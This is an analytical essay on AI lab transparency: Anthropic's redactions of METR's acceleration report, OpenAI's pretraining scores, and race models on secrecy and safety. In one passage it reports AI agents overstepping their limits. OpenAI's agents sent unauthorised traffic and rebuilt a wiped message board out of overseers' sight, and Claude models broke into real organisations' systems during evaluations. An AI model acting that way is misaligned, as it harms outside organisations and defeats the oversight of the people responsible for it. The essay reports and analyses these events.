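METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence it could not discuss consisted of key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some of METR's conclusions depend on this material much more than others do.

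| Conclusion | How far an outsider can check it |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores rose about 1.9 times as fast | Partly. METR published its alternative estimates, and anyone can test the released models |
| Faster growth in compute was not the cause | Hardly. Anthropic regards compute information as commercially sensitive |
| AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration | Hardly. METR could summarise interviews and polls, but not the estimates of algorithmic progress |
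| No major bottleneck is likely to stop progress in the next 12 months | No. Anthropic cut the details |

The missing details matter most for the conclusion about bottlenecks. Anyone forecasting AI progress needs to know whether a shortage of data, chips or new ideas will soon slow it. METR saw no sign of a serious shortage, but it had changed its mind several times as Anthropic gave it more detailed information, and it was not confident in its final view. Readers without that information cannot tell whether more detail would have changed METR's mind again.

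METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Redacting ambiguous evidence does more harm than redacting clear evidence, because other experts might interpret it differently if they could see it. A summary of clear evidence is nearly as good as the original, since competent people would reach the same conclusion.

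METR had been in a better position that spring, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). METR thought the published evidence was inadequate and would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. Outsiders could follow this reasoning because the model was already public. They have no similar evidence for Model 4.

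In the same review, METR noticed that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a "no". Most readers would not have spotted this from the summary. The mistake was small, but it shows what a second reader with the underlying data can find.

Redaction can also change the meaning of a sentence. Brinsa compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

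The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. But the public wording implied that Anthropic had not yet reached 2, whereas the company privately thought it might have passed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but said they might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote, after reading the November report and Anthropic's safety policy, that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

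Anthropic could have published "about two, possibly more" in August without helping a rival train anything, so the redaction is hard to justify as protecting a training recipe.

### The roadmap defence

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, defended the redactions on the day METR's report came out. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his post. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and accepted that the company had "redacted a lot" and made METR's work harder to check. But he said that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would risk giving others a "roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

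Anthropic had made a more general version of this argument in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some information would help malicious people and some, such as compute or training details, was commercially sensitive. It offered evaluators deep access instead. METR recorded Anthropic's reason for the November redactions but did not endorse it, and wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

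McCandlish's argument is strong for some of the missing evidence. If most of Anthropic's gains came from, say, a new way of choosing data, knowing this could save a rival months of experiments on other ideas. Anthropic has good reason to withhold such details, especially if it believes faster progress elsewhere is dangerous.

Anthropic redacted estimates of how much its algorithms had improved, as well as the causes. One possible reason is that several such figures together can reveal a cause. If pretraining became three times as efficient while reinforcement learning barely improved, a rival would know which team to enlarge. Anthropic could have avoided that problem by allowing METR to publish one rounded total for all algorithmic progress. METR notes that some of the redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they cover. That may be true of particular methods, but it is less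 plausible for a total.

Details of bottlenecks are the most awkward case. If Anthropic has found a way round a shortage that other labs still expect to slow them down, a description would be very useful to those labs, but a government deciding whether to intervene needs the same information. thezvi would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report at all. He suggested that Congress ask for the full version, taking up the journalist Kelsey Piper's idea that it subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could get the evidence to officials without publishing it, but they would need advisers who could interpret data that had left both METR and Anthropic uncertain.

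Cotra (2026) objected to this kind of reliance on experts before METR published. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra argued that the science of losing control of AI is too young for people to talk about "verifying" and "auditing" companies' safety. Companies do not make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control. Investors can rely on an accountant's signature because accountants apply agreed rules. METR had no such rules for judging how much AI speeds up research, so its verdict depends heavily on how a few people weighed the evidence.

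McCandlish argued that reviewers form a clearer picture when they have more access. The November report supports this, since METR reached conclusions that nobody could have reached from public data. But giving one organisation access does not help other scientists find its mistakes.

Readers who cannot judge the evidence can still consider how independent the assessor is. METR disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. It also acknowledged that criticising a company's redactions could affect its own future access.

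The access had already shrunk during the project. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion. As a result, METR itself can't answer the question, whereas with a redaction it would still have seen the evidence.

McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its progress "in the coming weeks", including where it stood under its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic does not need anyone's permission to disclose its own figures, so this report could include some of the totals missing from METR's. The report would be most useful if METR could then say whether the figures matched the ones METR had seen.

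### OpenAI's pretraining scores

On 22 November OpenAI published log-perplexity figures for its models, a measure of progress it had previously kept private. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented the figures as a first step and proposed that all developers report theirs.

Log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen in training. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and the text has *N* tokens, the log-perplexity is

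−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*.

Suppose a model gave the three tokens of a text probabilities of 90%, 50% and 20%. The negative natural logarithms of these are 0.11, 0.69 and 1.61, and their average is 0.80. The average would be 0 if the model had given every token a probability of 100%. Perplexity is e raised to the average, here about 2.23, which means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing between 2.23 equally likely tokens. The reciprocal, 45%, is the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the right tokens.

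The conversions below use natural logarithms, as is usual for training losses. With base-2 logarithms, the perplexities would be 1.99 for GPT-3.5, 1.88 for GPT-4 and 1.69 for OpenAI's later model.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.27 | 44% |
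| The OpenAI model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| The range in which Pachocki expects more new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | About 50% |

The small differences in score add up because they apply to every token. Pachocki describes a language model as a compressor, because a model that predicts a text well needs little extra information to reproduce it. A thousand tokens of the test data would compress to about 164 bytes with GPT-4's score and about 137 bytes with a score of 0.76.

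Pachocki argues that this one number largely describes a model's underlying abilities. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could use written reasoning productively. OpenAI's models became very good at hacking and mathematics once their scores fell below 0.8. He admits that nobody could have known in advance which ability would appear at which score. He wants developers to agree on a limit, stated in perplexity and other measurements, that none of them will cross until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

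### What rivals learn from the scores

OpenAI accepted that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of its position, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. The most useful information for a rival is probably that pretraining is producing gains again. thezvi read OpenAI's graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, and then a large improvement starting with GPT-5.3. A company that had moved most of its money from pretraining to reinforcement learning would have reason to reconsider.

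Pachocki also told rivals that the rapid gains of 2026 came mostly from long-term research and investment in compute, and only in small part from AI doing the work, although AI had contributed meaningful design ideas to the most recent models. He thinks AI could produce a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. Statements like these make the goal more attractive to competitors, as demonstrating a result without publishing the method does, although Pachocki wants competitors to agree not to race towards it.

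OpenAI left out the architecture, training compute, data mixture and algorithms behind the improvement. Another lab trying to reach 0.76 would still have to work out how, and it could not measure how far behind OpenAI it was, because the test data come from OpenAI's internal codebase. Pachocki chose this dataset because OpenAI relies on it most today, and warned that it is a poor measure of the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose training data contained much less code.

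Microsoft can see how far it trails the 0.76 model, but Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developers cannot see how far they do. Microsoft uses the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) as OpenAI, so the two companies' scores are directly comparable. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said that OpenAI had given it permission to report a score on the same test, and that MAI-2 Base had scored 0.819. He put the model in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

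### Doubts about the measure

Log-perplexities are not comparable between companies that use different tokenizers. Suppose that two equally good models read the same 12,000 bytes of code, and the negative logarithms add up to 3,000 for each. If one company's tokenizer splits the code into 4,000 tokens and the other's into 3,000, their log-perplexities are 0.75 and 1.00. Suleyman suggested reporting bits per byte instead, which would give both models a score of 0.36.

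The problem may affect OpenAI's own graph. thezvi mentions a concern that OpenAI did not correct for a change in tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer splits the code into fewer tokens, each token carries more information and is harder to predict, so the graph would understate the later models' progress. If it splits the code into more tokens, the graph would overstate their progress.

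According to thezvi, Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, is concerned that the shape of the graph may be an artefact of the measurement. But thezvi doubts this, while noting that OpenAI has only a small amount of test data. A small sample alone would probably not produce a fall of 0.15. If the loss on a single token had a standard deviation of 1.5 and the test contained 10,000 independent tokens (both figures are invented), the standard error would be 0.015, a tenth of the fall. Tokens from the same file are not independent, so the true error would be larger, and the third decimal place in a score such as Microsoft's would mean little.

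Overlap between training and test data would be a more serious problem, because a larger test would not fix it. If OpenAI trained recent models on code that closely resembles the test files, those models could score better without being more capable. OpenAI held the test data out of training, but outsiders cannot check how similar the training code was to it.

Some of any text is unpredictable, so the score has a floor, and its value is also unknown. If the floor were 0.60, a model that improved from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed about half of its avoidable error. If it were 0.30, the same improvement would remove only about a quarter. Pachocki expects smaller gains in the score to bring larger gains in ability as models approach the floor, so a limit that looked cautious could prove too loose.

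Perplexity also does not capture anything that happens after pretraining. Reasoning models are much more capable than GPT-4, but written reasoning does not improve the score. A limit of 0.90 set in 2023 would hardly have affected OpenAI for most of the next three years, while it was developing reasoning models. Pachocki acknowledges this gap and the difficulty of comparing labs. Another METR employee, posting in a personal capacity as Tenobrus, was unsure whether perplexity was the right measure for pacing AI development but thought it much better than compute alone, because labs are getting more out of each unit of compute.

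### Whether OpenAI's disclosure undercuts Anthropic's redactions

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thanked the company and added "More than Anthropic did!" The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin suspected that METR's unredacted report contained the equivalent scores for Anthropic's models. He argued that those scores could not be very commercially sensitive if OpenAI was willing to release its own.

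Calvin said he had no inside information, but his suspicion is reasonable. METR's summary of the data it saw includes historical figures on "overall model strength in pretraining", and log-perplexity is an obvious way to measure that. Anthropic could publish a pretraining score for each of its models without saying what had improved them, so McCandlish's worry about a roadmap applies only weakly.

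The comparison has limits. OpenAI said it had thought carefully about how publishing the scores could hurt it competitively, so it did not consider publication harmless. A lab whose scores are improving fast may attract customers and investors by publishing them, whereas a lab with poor scores might lose both. OpenAI also chose the test, the models and the date. It released nothing like the details of bottlenecks and algorithmic progress that Anthropic cut from METR's report, so its decision is no evidence that Anthropic could safely have published those.

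Anthropic may also have had a legal reason to keep quiet, since it went public that November. thezvi says a quiet period, in which a newly listed company limits what it says publicly, ran until 14 December. He also points to Section 11 of the Securities Act, which lets investors sue over important omissions from the registration document a company files before selling shares. If Anthropic published pretraining scores soon after listing, investors could ask why the document had left them out, and challenge every choice behind the numbers.

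This is a blogger's legal argument, but the risk is plausible. The argument explains Anthropic's silence after 22 November better than it explains the redactions of 5 November. McCandlish gave commercial sensitivity and the roadmap as his reasons, and did not mention securities law. Anthropic also let METR publish the 1.9 figure weeks before the planned share sale, when investors could have asked similar questions about it. Microsoft's disclosure does not refute the argument, because Microsoft listed its shares decades ago and one model's score matters little to a company of its size.

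The end of the quiet period removes part of the legal obstacle. If Anthropic publishes comparable scores soon after 14 December, the law was probably an important reason for the delay. If it neither publishes them nor explains why, commercial secrecy becomes the more likely explanation, although Section 11 would still give its lawyers some reason for caution.

Even if every lab published its scores, outsiders would have to trust each company's measurements. OpenAI's figures are precise but have not been independently confirmed, while METR's estimate is independent and was made by people who had seen Anthropic's records, but is much vaguer. An evaluator could produce scores that are both precise and independent by keeping a private collection of text, running each lab's base model on it under supervision, and publishing the result in bits per byte. The labs would not see the text, so they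 could not train on it, and the evaluator would not need to know how they had built their models. As a smaller first step, METR, which has already seen Anthropic's data on pretraining, could publish how much the scores have improved since October 2025 if the company gave permission.

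## Whether a longer lead makes development safer

Withholding a recipe may hold followers back for a few months, but this reduces danger only if the leading lab spends the time on safety. People who want to keep a lead often assume it will. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that every month of lead would matter for safety, because developers in a tight race would have to abandon caution. Dario Amodei suggested in an interview with ChinaTalk that someone with a two-year lead could perhaps spend six months of it making sure of what they were building. The same share of a three-month lead would be about three weeks.

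### When rivals can see each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability *c*, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ, and then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

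Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the best team is ahead of the next by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which would also be its chance of success. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is not worth the risk as long as *s* is at most Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses that level of safety, or 1 if its lead is bigger than *e*. Doubling a small lead therefore doubles the leader's safety, which is the simplest form of the premise behind withholding.

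Averaging over all the leads that chance could produce, the probability of disaster with *n* teams, when µ is at least *e*, is

(µ − *e*)^(*n*+1) / (*e*(*n* + 1)µ^*n*) − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + 1.

For two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) and µ = 2, the average risk is 1/12 − 2/3 + 1, or about 42%. The risk is lower if the teams know less. The table compares the average with a single race between teams whose capabilities are 1.6 and 1.2.

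| What each team knows | Leader's safety in the single race | Risk in the single race | Average risk over all races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both teams' capabilities | 0.4 | 60% | 42% |
| Only its own capability | 0.8 | 20% | 33% |
| Neither capability | 1 | 0% | 0% |

A leader that discovers a rival close behind takes fewer precautions to stay ahead. In this example, teams that know nothing about capabilities already take every precaution, so information can only make them take fewer. But a leader that doesn't know how far ahead it is can't use a large lead to take more precautions. A team that knows only its own capability of 1.6 chooses a safety level of 0.8 whether its rival's capability is 1.2 or 0.2.

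"Information" here means knowledge of each team's capability, not its methods. Withholding a recipe would instead keep the follower's capability down. If it lowered the weaker team's capability from 1.2 to 1.0 and both teams knew this, the leader's safety would rise to 0.6 and the risk would fall from 60% to 40%. Secrecy could also keep other teams out of contention. With five teams that know each other's capabilities, the average risk is 67%.

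However, Armstrong and colleagues also suggest sharing technologies or discoveries to build trust, and note that secrecy can hinder this. In their model, halving the enmity between the two teams, to *e* = 0.5, cuts the average risk from 42% to 23%. Publishing a method could therefore make a race more dangerous by narrowing the gap and less dangerous by making the rivals less hostile, and it is unclear from the model which effect is larger.

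### When labs share every method

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a model in which openness looks much safer. Three labs are trying to get from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research, and spends a fixed 5% on safety research. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a lab that arrives sooner usually has less of it. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future earnings of all three.

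The labs also compete for a prize, commercial leadership, and a head start improves a lab's odds of winning it. Gan compares the labs' choices by asking how much danger a month of delay must remove before a lab will accept it. He measures danger as cumulative hazard *H*, which corresponds to a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−*H*). A racing lab accepts the month only if it lowers *H* by at least

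*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a month's head start affects the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, *r* at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the threshold is about 8.3% a month. If one rule set the same pace for all three, the threshold would be only *r*, or 0.25%, because delaying everyone together does not change who wins.

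In Gan's model, racing labs spend half their compute on capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumed the compute share and set the strength of the contest to fit these figures. The results illustrate the argument and are not measurements. When he started from a 25% risk instead, the common rule reduced it to about 4%.

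Now suppose that every lab publishes each capability finding immediately. All three labs then work from the same frontier, so none can get ahead and the contest for the prize no longer rewards speed. Each lab's research also changes the arrival date and the danger for everyone. Because a lab causes a third of the change in both, the thirds cancel when it weighs one against the other, and it counts the whole danger instead of only its own part. Its threshold falls to 0.25%, and the labs slow to the coordinated pace without a rule requiring it.

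Gan calls this a benchmark and gives three reasons why real releases fall short of it. Labs publish after a delay, keep some research private, and their findings reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. If Google DeepMind's reported six-month embargo gave it a six-month head start over two equal rivals, its chance of winning the prize in Gan's model would rise from 33% to 44%, so it would again have a reason to hurry.

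Withholding could also help in this model, but only if it removed a competitor altogether rather than delaying it by a few months. With two labs instead of three, each would use 11% of its compute for capability research and the risk would fall from 75% to 53%. With four, each would use as much as it could and the risk would rise to 81%.

### Why the models disagree

If full sharing made the two teams in *Racing to the Precipice* equally capable, and both knew it, neither would take precautions and disaster would be certain. Gan's model makes different assumptions, and in it the same equality makes the labs as safe as they would be under a common rule.

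| Assumption | Armstrong and colleagues | Gan |
|---|---|---|
| What the labs share | Knowledge of how capable each team is | Every capability method, at once |
| Whether an equal can still get ahead | Yes, by skimping on safety | No |
| Who bears the danger | Everyone, but a bitter rival that loses has nothing left to lose | Every lab, because each has a business that a catastrophe would destroy |
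| How the prize is split | The winner takes all when enmity is at its highest | One lab wins the prize, but every lab keeps its business if there is no catastrophe |
| What each lab chooses | How careful to be | How fast to go |

Gan's assumption about the prize is closer to the present AI industry, where several labs sell successful models at once. But labs with identical methods could still get ahead of one another by buying more chips or by testing less before a release. In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, compute explained most of the difference in performance at the frontier, so labs that shared their methods would probably compete on chips instead. Gan's result therefore probably overstates how much openness would slow the labs down. *Racing to the Precipice* probably overstates the danger of equality, because a company with a valuable business has more to lose than a team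 that gets nothing unless it wins.

### Whether a leader would slow down

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can develop at any speed up to a maximum, and can stop and restart, while safety research advances steadily at a lower speed. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does. The leader can pause to let safety research catch up, but the follower keeps developing, so the leader loses the extra profit from its lead.

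If the technology is not very dangerous, both firms race forever. If it is very dangerous, permanent racing is unstable, because a leader gains by holding back at least for a while. At intermediate levels of danger, the result depends on what the firms expect of each other. In one example, a leader facing a follower that will never stop racing earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit if it slows down and 0.3448 if it keeps racing, so it gives up safety for a gain of about 1.5%. If it expected the follower to stop racing after catching up, it would slow down.

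In the model, when safety research is far behind, the leader keeps racing even if the follower would cooperate, because waiting would take too long. This counts against the idea that leaders use their leads for safety, since extra time would be most useful in that situation.

A lead can still reduce risk if its holder is more careful than these firms. In Gan's model, if one of the three labs alone slowed to the coordinated pace, the others would cut their research share from 50% to 35% and the risk would fall from 75% to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what a common rule would achieve. When Gan raised the share that every lab spent on safety from 5% to 25% without making them slow down, they raced harder, and the risk fell only to 54%.

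### What labs have done with their leads

The best example of a lab using its lead to be cautious is still Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude in 2022. OpenAI had a longer lead in reasoning models before it released o1, but there is no public account of how much of that time it spent on safety. Outsiders also cannot tell how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, because the company dropped METR's planned check.

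Events before the Hugging Face attack suggest that a leading lab doesn't automatically use its time well. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. When OpenAI rebuilt the service its agents had been using and wiped their message board, the agents built a new board within days of the evaluations restarting. An interruption improves safety only if the lab finds and fixes the cause of the problem before it resumes.

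OpenAI's disclosure of the attack prompted Anthropic to scan about 141,000 of its own evaluation transcripts. It found three incidents, later four, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic already had the transcripts and could have searched them earlier. Disclosure can prompt other labs to check their own records, which is a good reason to publish safety findings quickly, whether or not a lab publishes its methods.

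That September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic had tried to put caution before speed, but that he had recently become convinced this was not enough and that the whole industry had to slow the rate at which models improve. His change of mind matters because Anthropic had long relied on the idea that a careful lab at the frontier would make AI development safer. Pacing, as he defined it, would let training continue while giving companies time to make models safe and outside evaluators time to confirm it.

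Amodei thought calls for a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the time. He wrote that studying that period's weak models for deception was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from current models, and he believed an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wanted to use the time for better-run operations, alignment, interpretability and testing.

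If he is right, months gained by withholding methods in 2023 were worth much less than months gained now. Gan's calibration also suggests this, since it puts three-quarters of the danger in the last three of the 18 months. Both fit Bostrom's view that early secrecy gains little.

Anthropic committed to only the first of Amodei's three steps, letting in embedded evaluators. The second, limiting the pace of progress across companies in democratic countries, requires the cooperation of other companies and, in part, government support. The third is coordination with authoritarian governments. The leading company therefore agreed to let outsiders monitor its pace before it agreed to slow down. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, has said that the company doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, so nobody can say how much time would be enough.

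Financial commitments make it harder for a lab to use its lead for safety work. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with such commitments needs the revenue that comes from being ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to list its shares when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. A slowdown that applied equally to every lab would preserve Anthropic's position, which is a good reason not to let the company set the terms but is not evidence that slowing down would be a mistake.

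Labs could provide better evidence by publishing two figures that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose: how long a lab takes to build a system and how long it takes to check it. If a lab's lead grew by three months but its checking time did not change, it would be hard to argue that the lab had used the extra time for safety.

### Keeping a lead over China

Amodei also said that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He supports restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation. He accepts that the perceived need to stay ahead limits how far democratic countries can slow down, and he thinks the stronger forms of global agreement are unlikely.

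A lab or country that slows down for safety gives up some of its lead. If American labs were six months ahead and stopped capability work for four while Chinese labs continued at full speed, their lead would shrink to two months. People who value the lead for its own sake will not want to give it up. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), President Trump opposed slowing down for this reason, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Under his policy, withholding methods would help the United States stay ahead but would give safety researchers no extra time.

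How much a country loses by slowing down depends on where its lead comes from. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, rather than being a few months ahead in research. He concludes that the United States could slow its capability work and lose little, because it would keep the chips. He acknowledges that the argument could fail, for example if export controls stopped working or if China pooled its compute and American companies could not. Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier models and says that democracies have a substantial lead in it. If compute is the real advantage, withholding recipes matters less to the race with China than the labs' secrecy suggests, although Amodei's concern about theft and distillation shows that he thinks knowledge matters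 too.

Policymakers need to define a lead before they can decide how much of it to give up. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities a country should lead on, by how much and for how long. Amodei's proposal would be easier to judge if he said how many months of lead over China he thought were enough.

### Racing out of sight

Secrecy can also hide how close a race is. Fudenberg and Koh added this to their model by assuming that a rival sees a firm's progress only when the firm deploys a model, after a fixed delay. Two firms agree to advance no faster than safety research, and each threatens to race if it catches the other cheating. A firm that cheats can race unseen until its first faster model appears, and by then it has a lead that its rival cannot close.

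Their formula is simple if the hazard is constant. With the profit and discount figures from their example, safety research advancing at half the maximum speed, and a hazard of 0.9 whenever capabilities are ahead of safety, cheating with a delay of *L* is worth

0.417 − 0.072e^(−2.4*L*)

per unit of initial profit, while keeping the agreement is worth 0.400.

| Delay before the rival sees (in the model's units of time) | Value of cheating | Does the agreement hold? |
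|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.345 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 0.382 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0.400 | Just |
| 1 | 0.410 | No |

The units in the example do not correspond to months, so it cannot show how much secrecy is too much for real labs. The delay matters only at moderate levels of danger. If the danger is low, the firms race no matter how much they can see. If it is high enough, they can keep to the agreed pace no matter how long the delay is.

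This seems to contradict *Racing to the Precipice*, where teams are safer if they know less about each other. But in that model each team makes only one choice, so it can respond to news of a close rival only by cutting its own precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep responding to each other, and seeing a rival's progress lets them enforce an agreement. Knowledge of rivals is therefore more useful when labs have agreed on limits and more dangerous otherwise. In late 2026 American labs had endorsed pacing in principle without agreeing on a limit, so publishing how far along they were could have made development either safer or more dangerous.

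A lab can show how capable its models are without revealing how it trained them, as OpenAI did when it published its pretraining scores. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators, who can report on progress inside a company before it releases a model. This would shorten the delay before outsiders learn of that progress only if the evaluators could publish promptly and the lab could not redact the figures that show how fast it is progressing. Anthropic, for example, redacted METR's estimates of its algorithmic progress.

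## Whether safety explains what labs withhold

Anthropic said it redacted those estimates because they were commercially sensitive and because publishing them risked helping others go faster. OpenAI had also cited competition and safety when it left details out of its GPT-4 report. Outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more, because a lab that feared a dangerous race and a lab that only wanted to protect its sales would both keep a better training method private. The two labs would probably differ in how they treated other kinds of information.

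### What each motive would lead a lab to do

A lab that withheld information mainly for safety would hide whatever could help someone build or misuse a dangerous system. It would publish bad results about its own models, because other developers could learn from them. It would be willing to disclose what it paid its data labellers. It would show its methods to outsiders who could keep them secret, and it would sometimes lose money by being cautious.

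A lab that withheld information mainly to stay ahead would hide anything a rival could copy, dangerous or not, and would become more secretive as rivals got closer. It would publish safety findings that reassured customers but not ones that hurt sales. It would also sell its best model as soon as it could.

The evidence on whether labs withhold work for safety or commercial reasons is mixed. Anthropic lost money by delaying Claude in 2022, and OpenAI published its pretraining scores although it thought they might help competitors. But soon after ChatGPT appeared, Google told its researchers to put products before papers, and Ilya Sutskever said in 2023 that competition was a more important reason than safety for OpenAI's secrecy at the time.

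Hiding an unflattering test result can be better evidence of a lab's motive than withholding a new architecture. Suppose, using invented numbers, that safety-minded and sales-minded labs would both withhold a new architecture 90% of the time. Seeing a lab withhold one is then no evidence of its motive. Suppose also that a safety-minded lab would hide an unflattering test result 30% of the time and a sales-minded lab 90% of the time. Someone who began with even odds and then learned that a lab had hidden such a result should think the lab three times as likely to be sales-minded as safety-minded.

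### The Transparency Index

The most systematic record of what developers disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities began in 2023. "Foundation model" is their term for a large model that people can adapt to many uses. The researchers ask 100 questions about each company and its flagship model, and give a point for each adequate disclosure. In the latest edition, 34 questions cover what goes into a model, such as data and compute, 30 cover the model itself, including its risks, and 36 cover its distribution and use. Two researchers score each question independently, and companies can contest the result.

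*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) uses the same questions as the year before and covers 14 developers, up from 10. Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored 13 companies on a revised list of questions in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Exame still treated the 2025 edition as current in October 2026, in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

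| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Not scored | 64 | 95 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | Not scored | Not scored | 32 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | Not scored | 55 | 18 |
| xAI | Not scored | Not scored | 14 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

The fall in the average score from 58 to 41 probably exaggerates the change. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. Participation also dropped. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The researchers had to compile reports themselves for six companies, including Anthropic, and these scored about half as high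 on average as the reports companies wrote.

Some of the decline is real, because companies stopped disclosing particular facts. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider for GPT-4 but named no provider for its reasoning model o3. Meta previously disclosed how many chips it used, but in 2025 it gave only the type and the total chip-hours. It also published no technical report for Llama 4, and no list of forbidden behaviours like the one it published for Llama 2. OpenAI said less than before about how it catches people who misuse its models.

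Only a few of these omissions would hinder a rival. Chip counts are mildly useful to a competitor, and details of how OpenAI detects misuse might help someone avoid detection. But Microsoft's role as a provider was already well known, and nobody could learn how to train a model from a list of forbidden behaviours. Neither safety nor competition explains those two omissions well. Some information may be missing only because nobody had time to fill in the form. One company that declined to take part told the researchers that its team was too busy.

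The Index is weak evidence of motive for other reasons too. It measures what companies disclose and doesn't record why they withhold the rest. It gives a point for a list of updates to a model the same weight as a point for the model's architecture. It also gives little credit for what a lab shares privately with evaluators or regulators, though a safety-minded lab might do most of its sharing that way.

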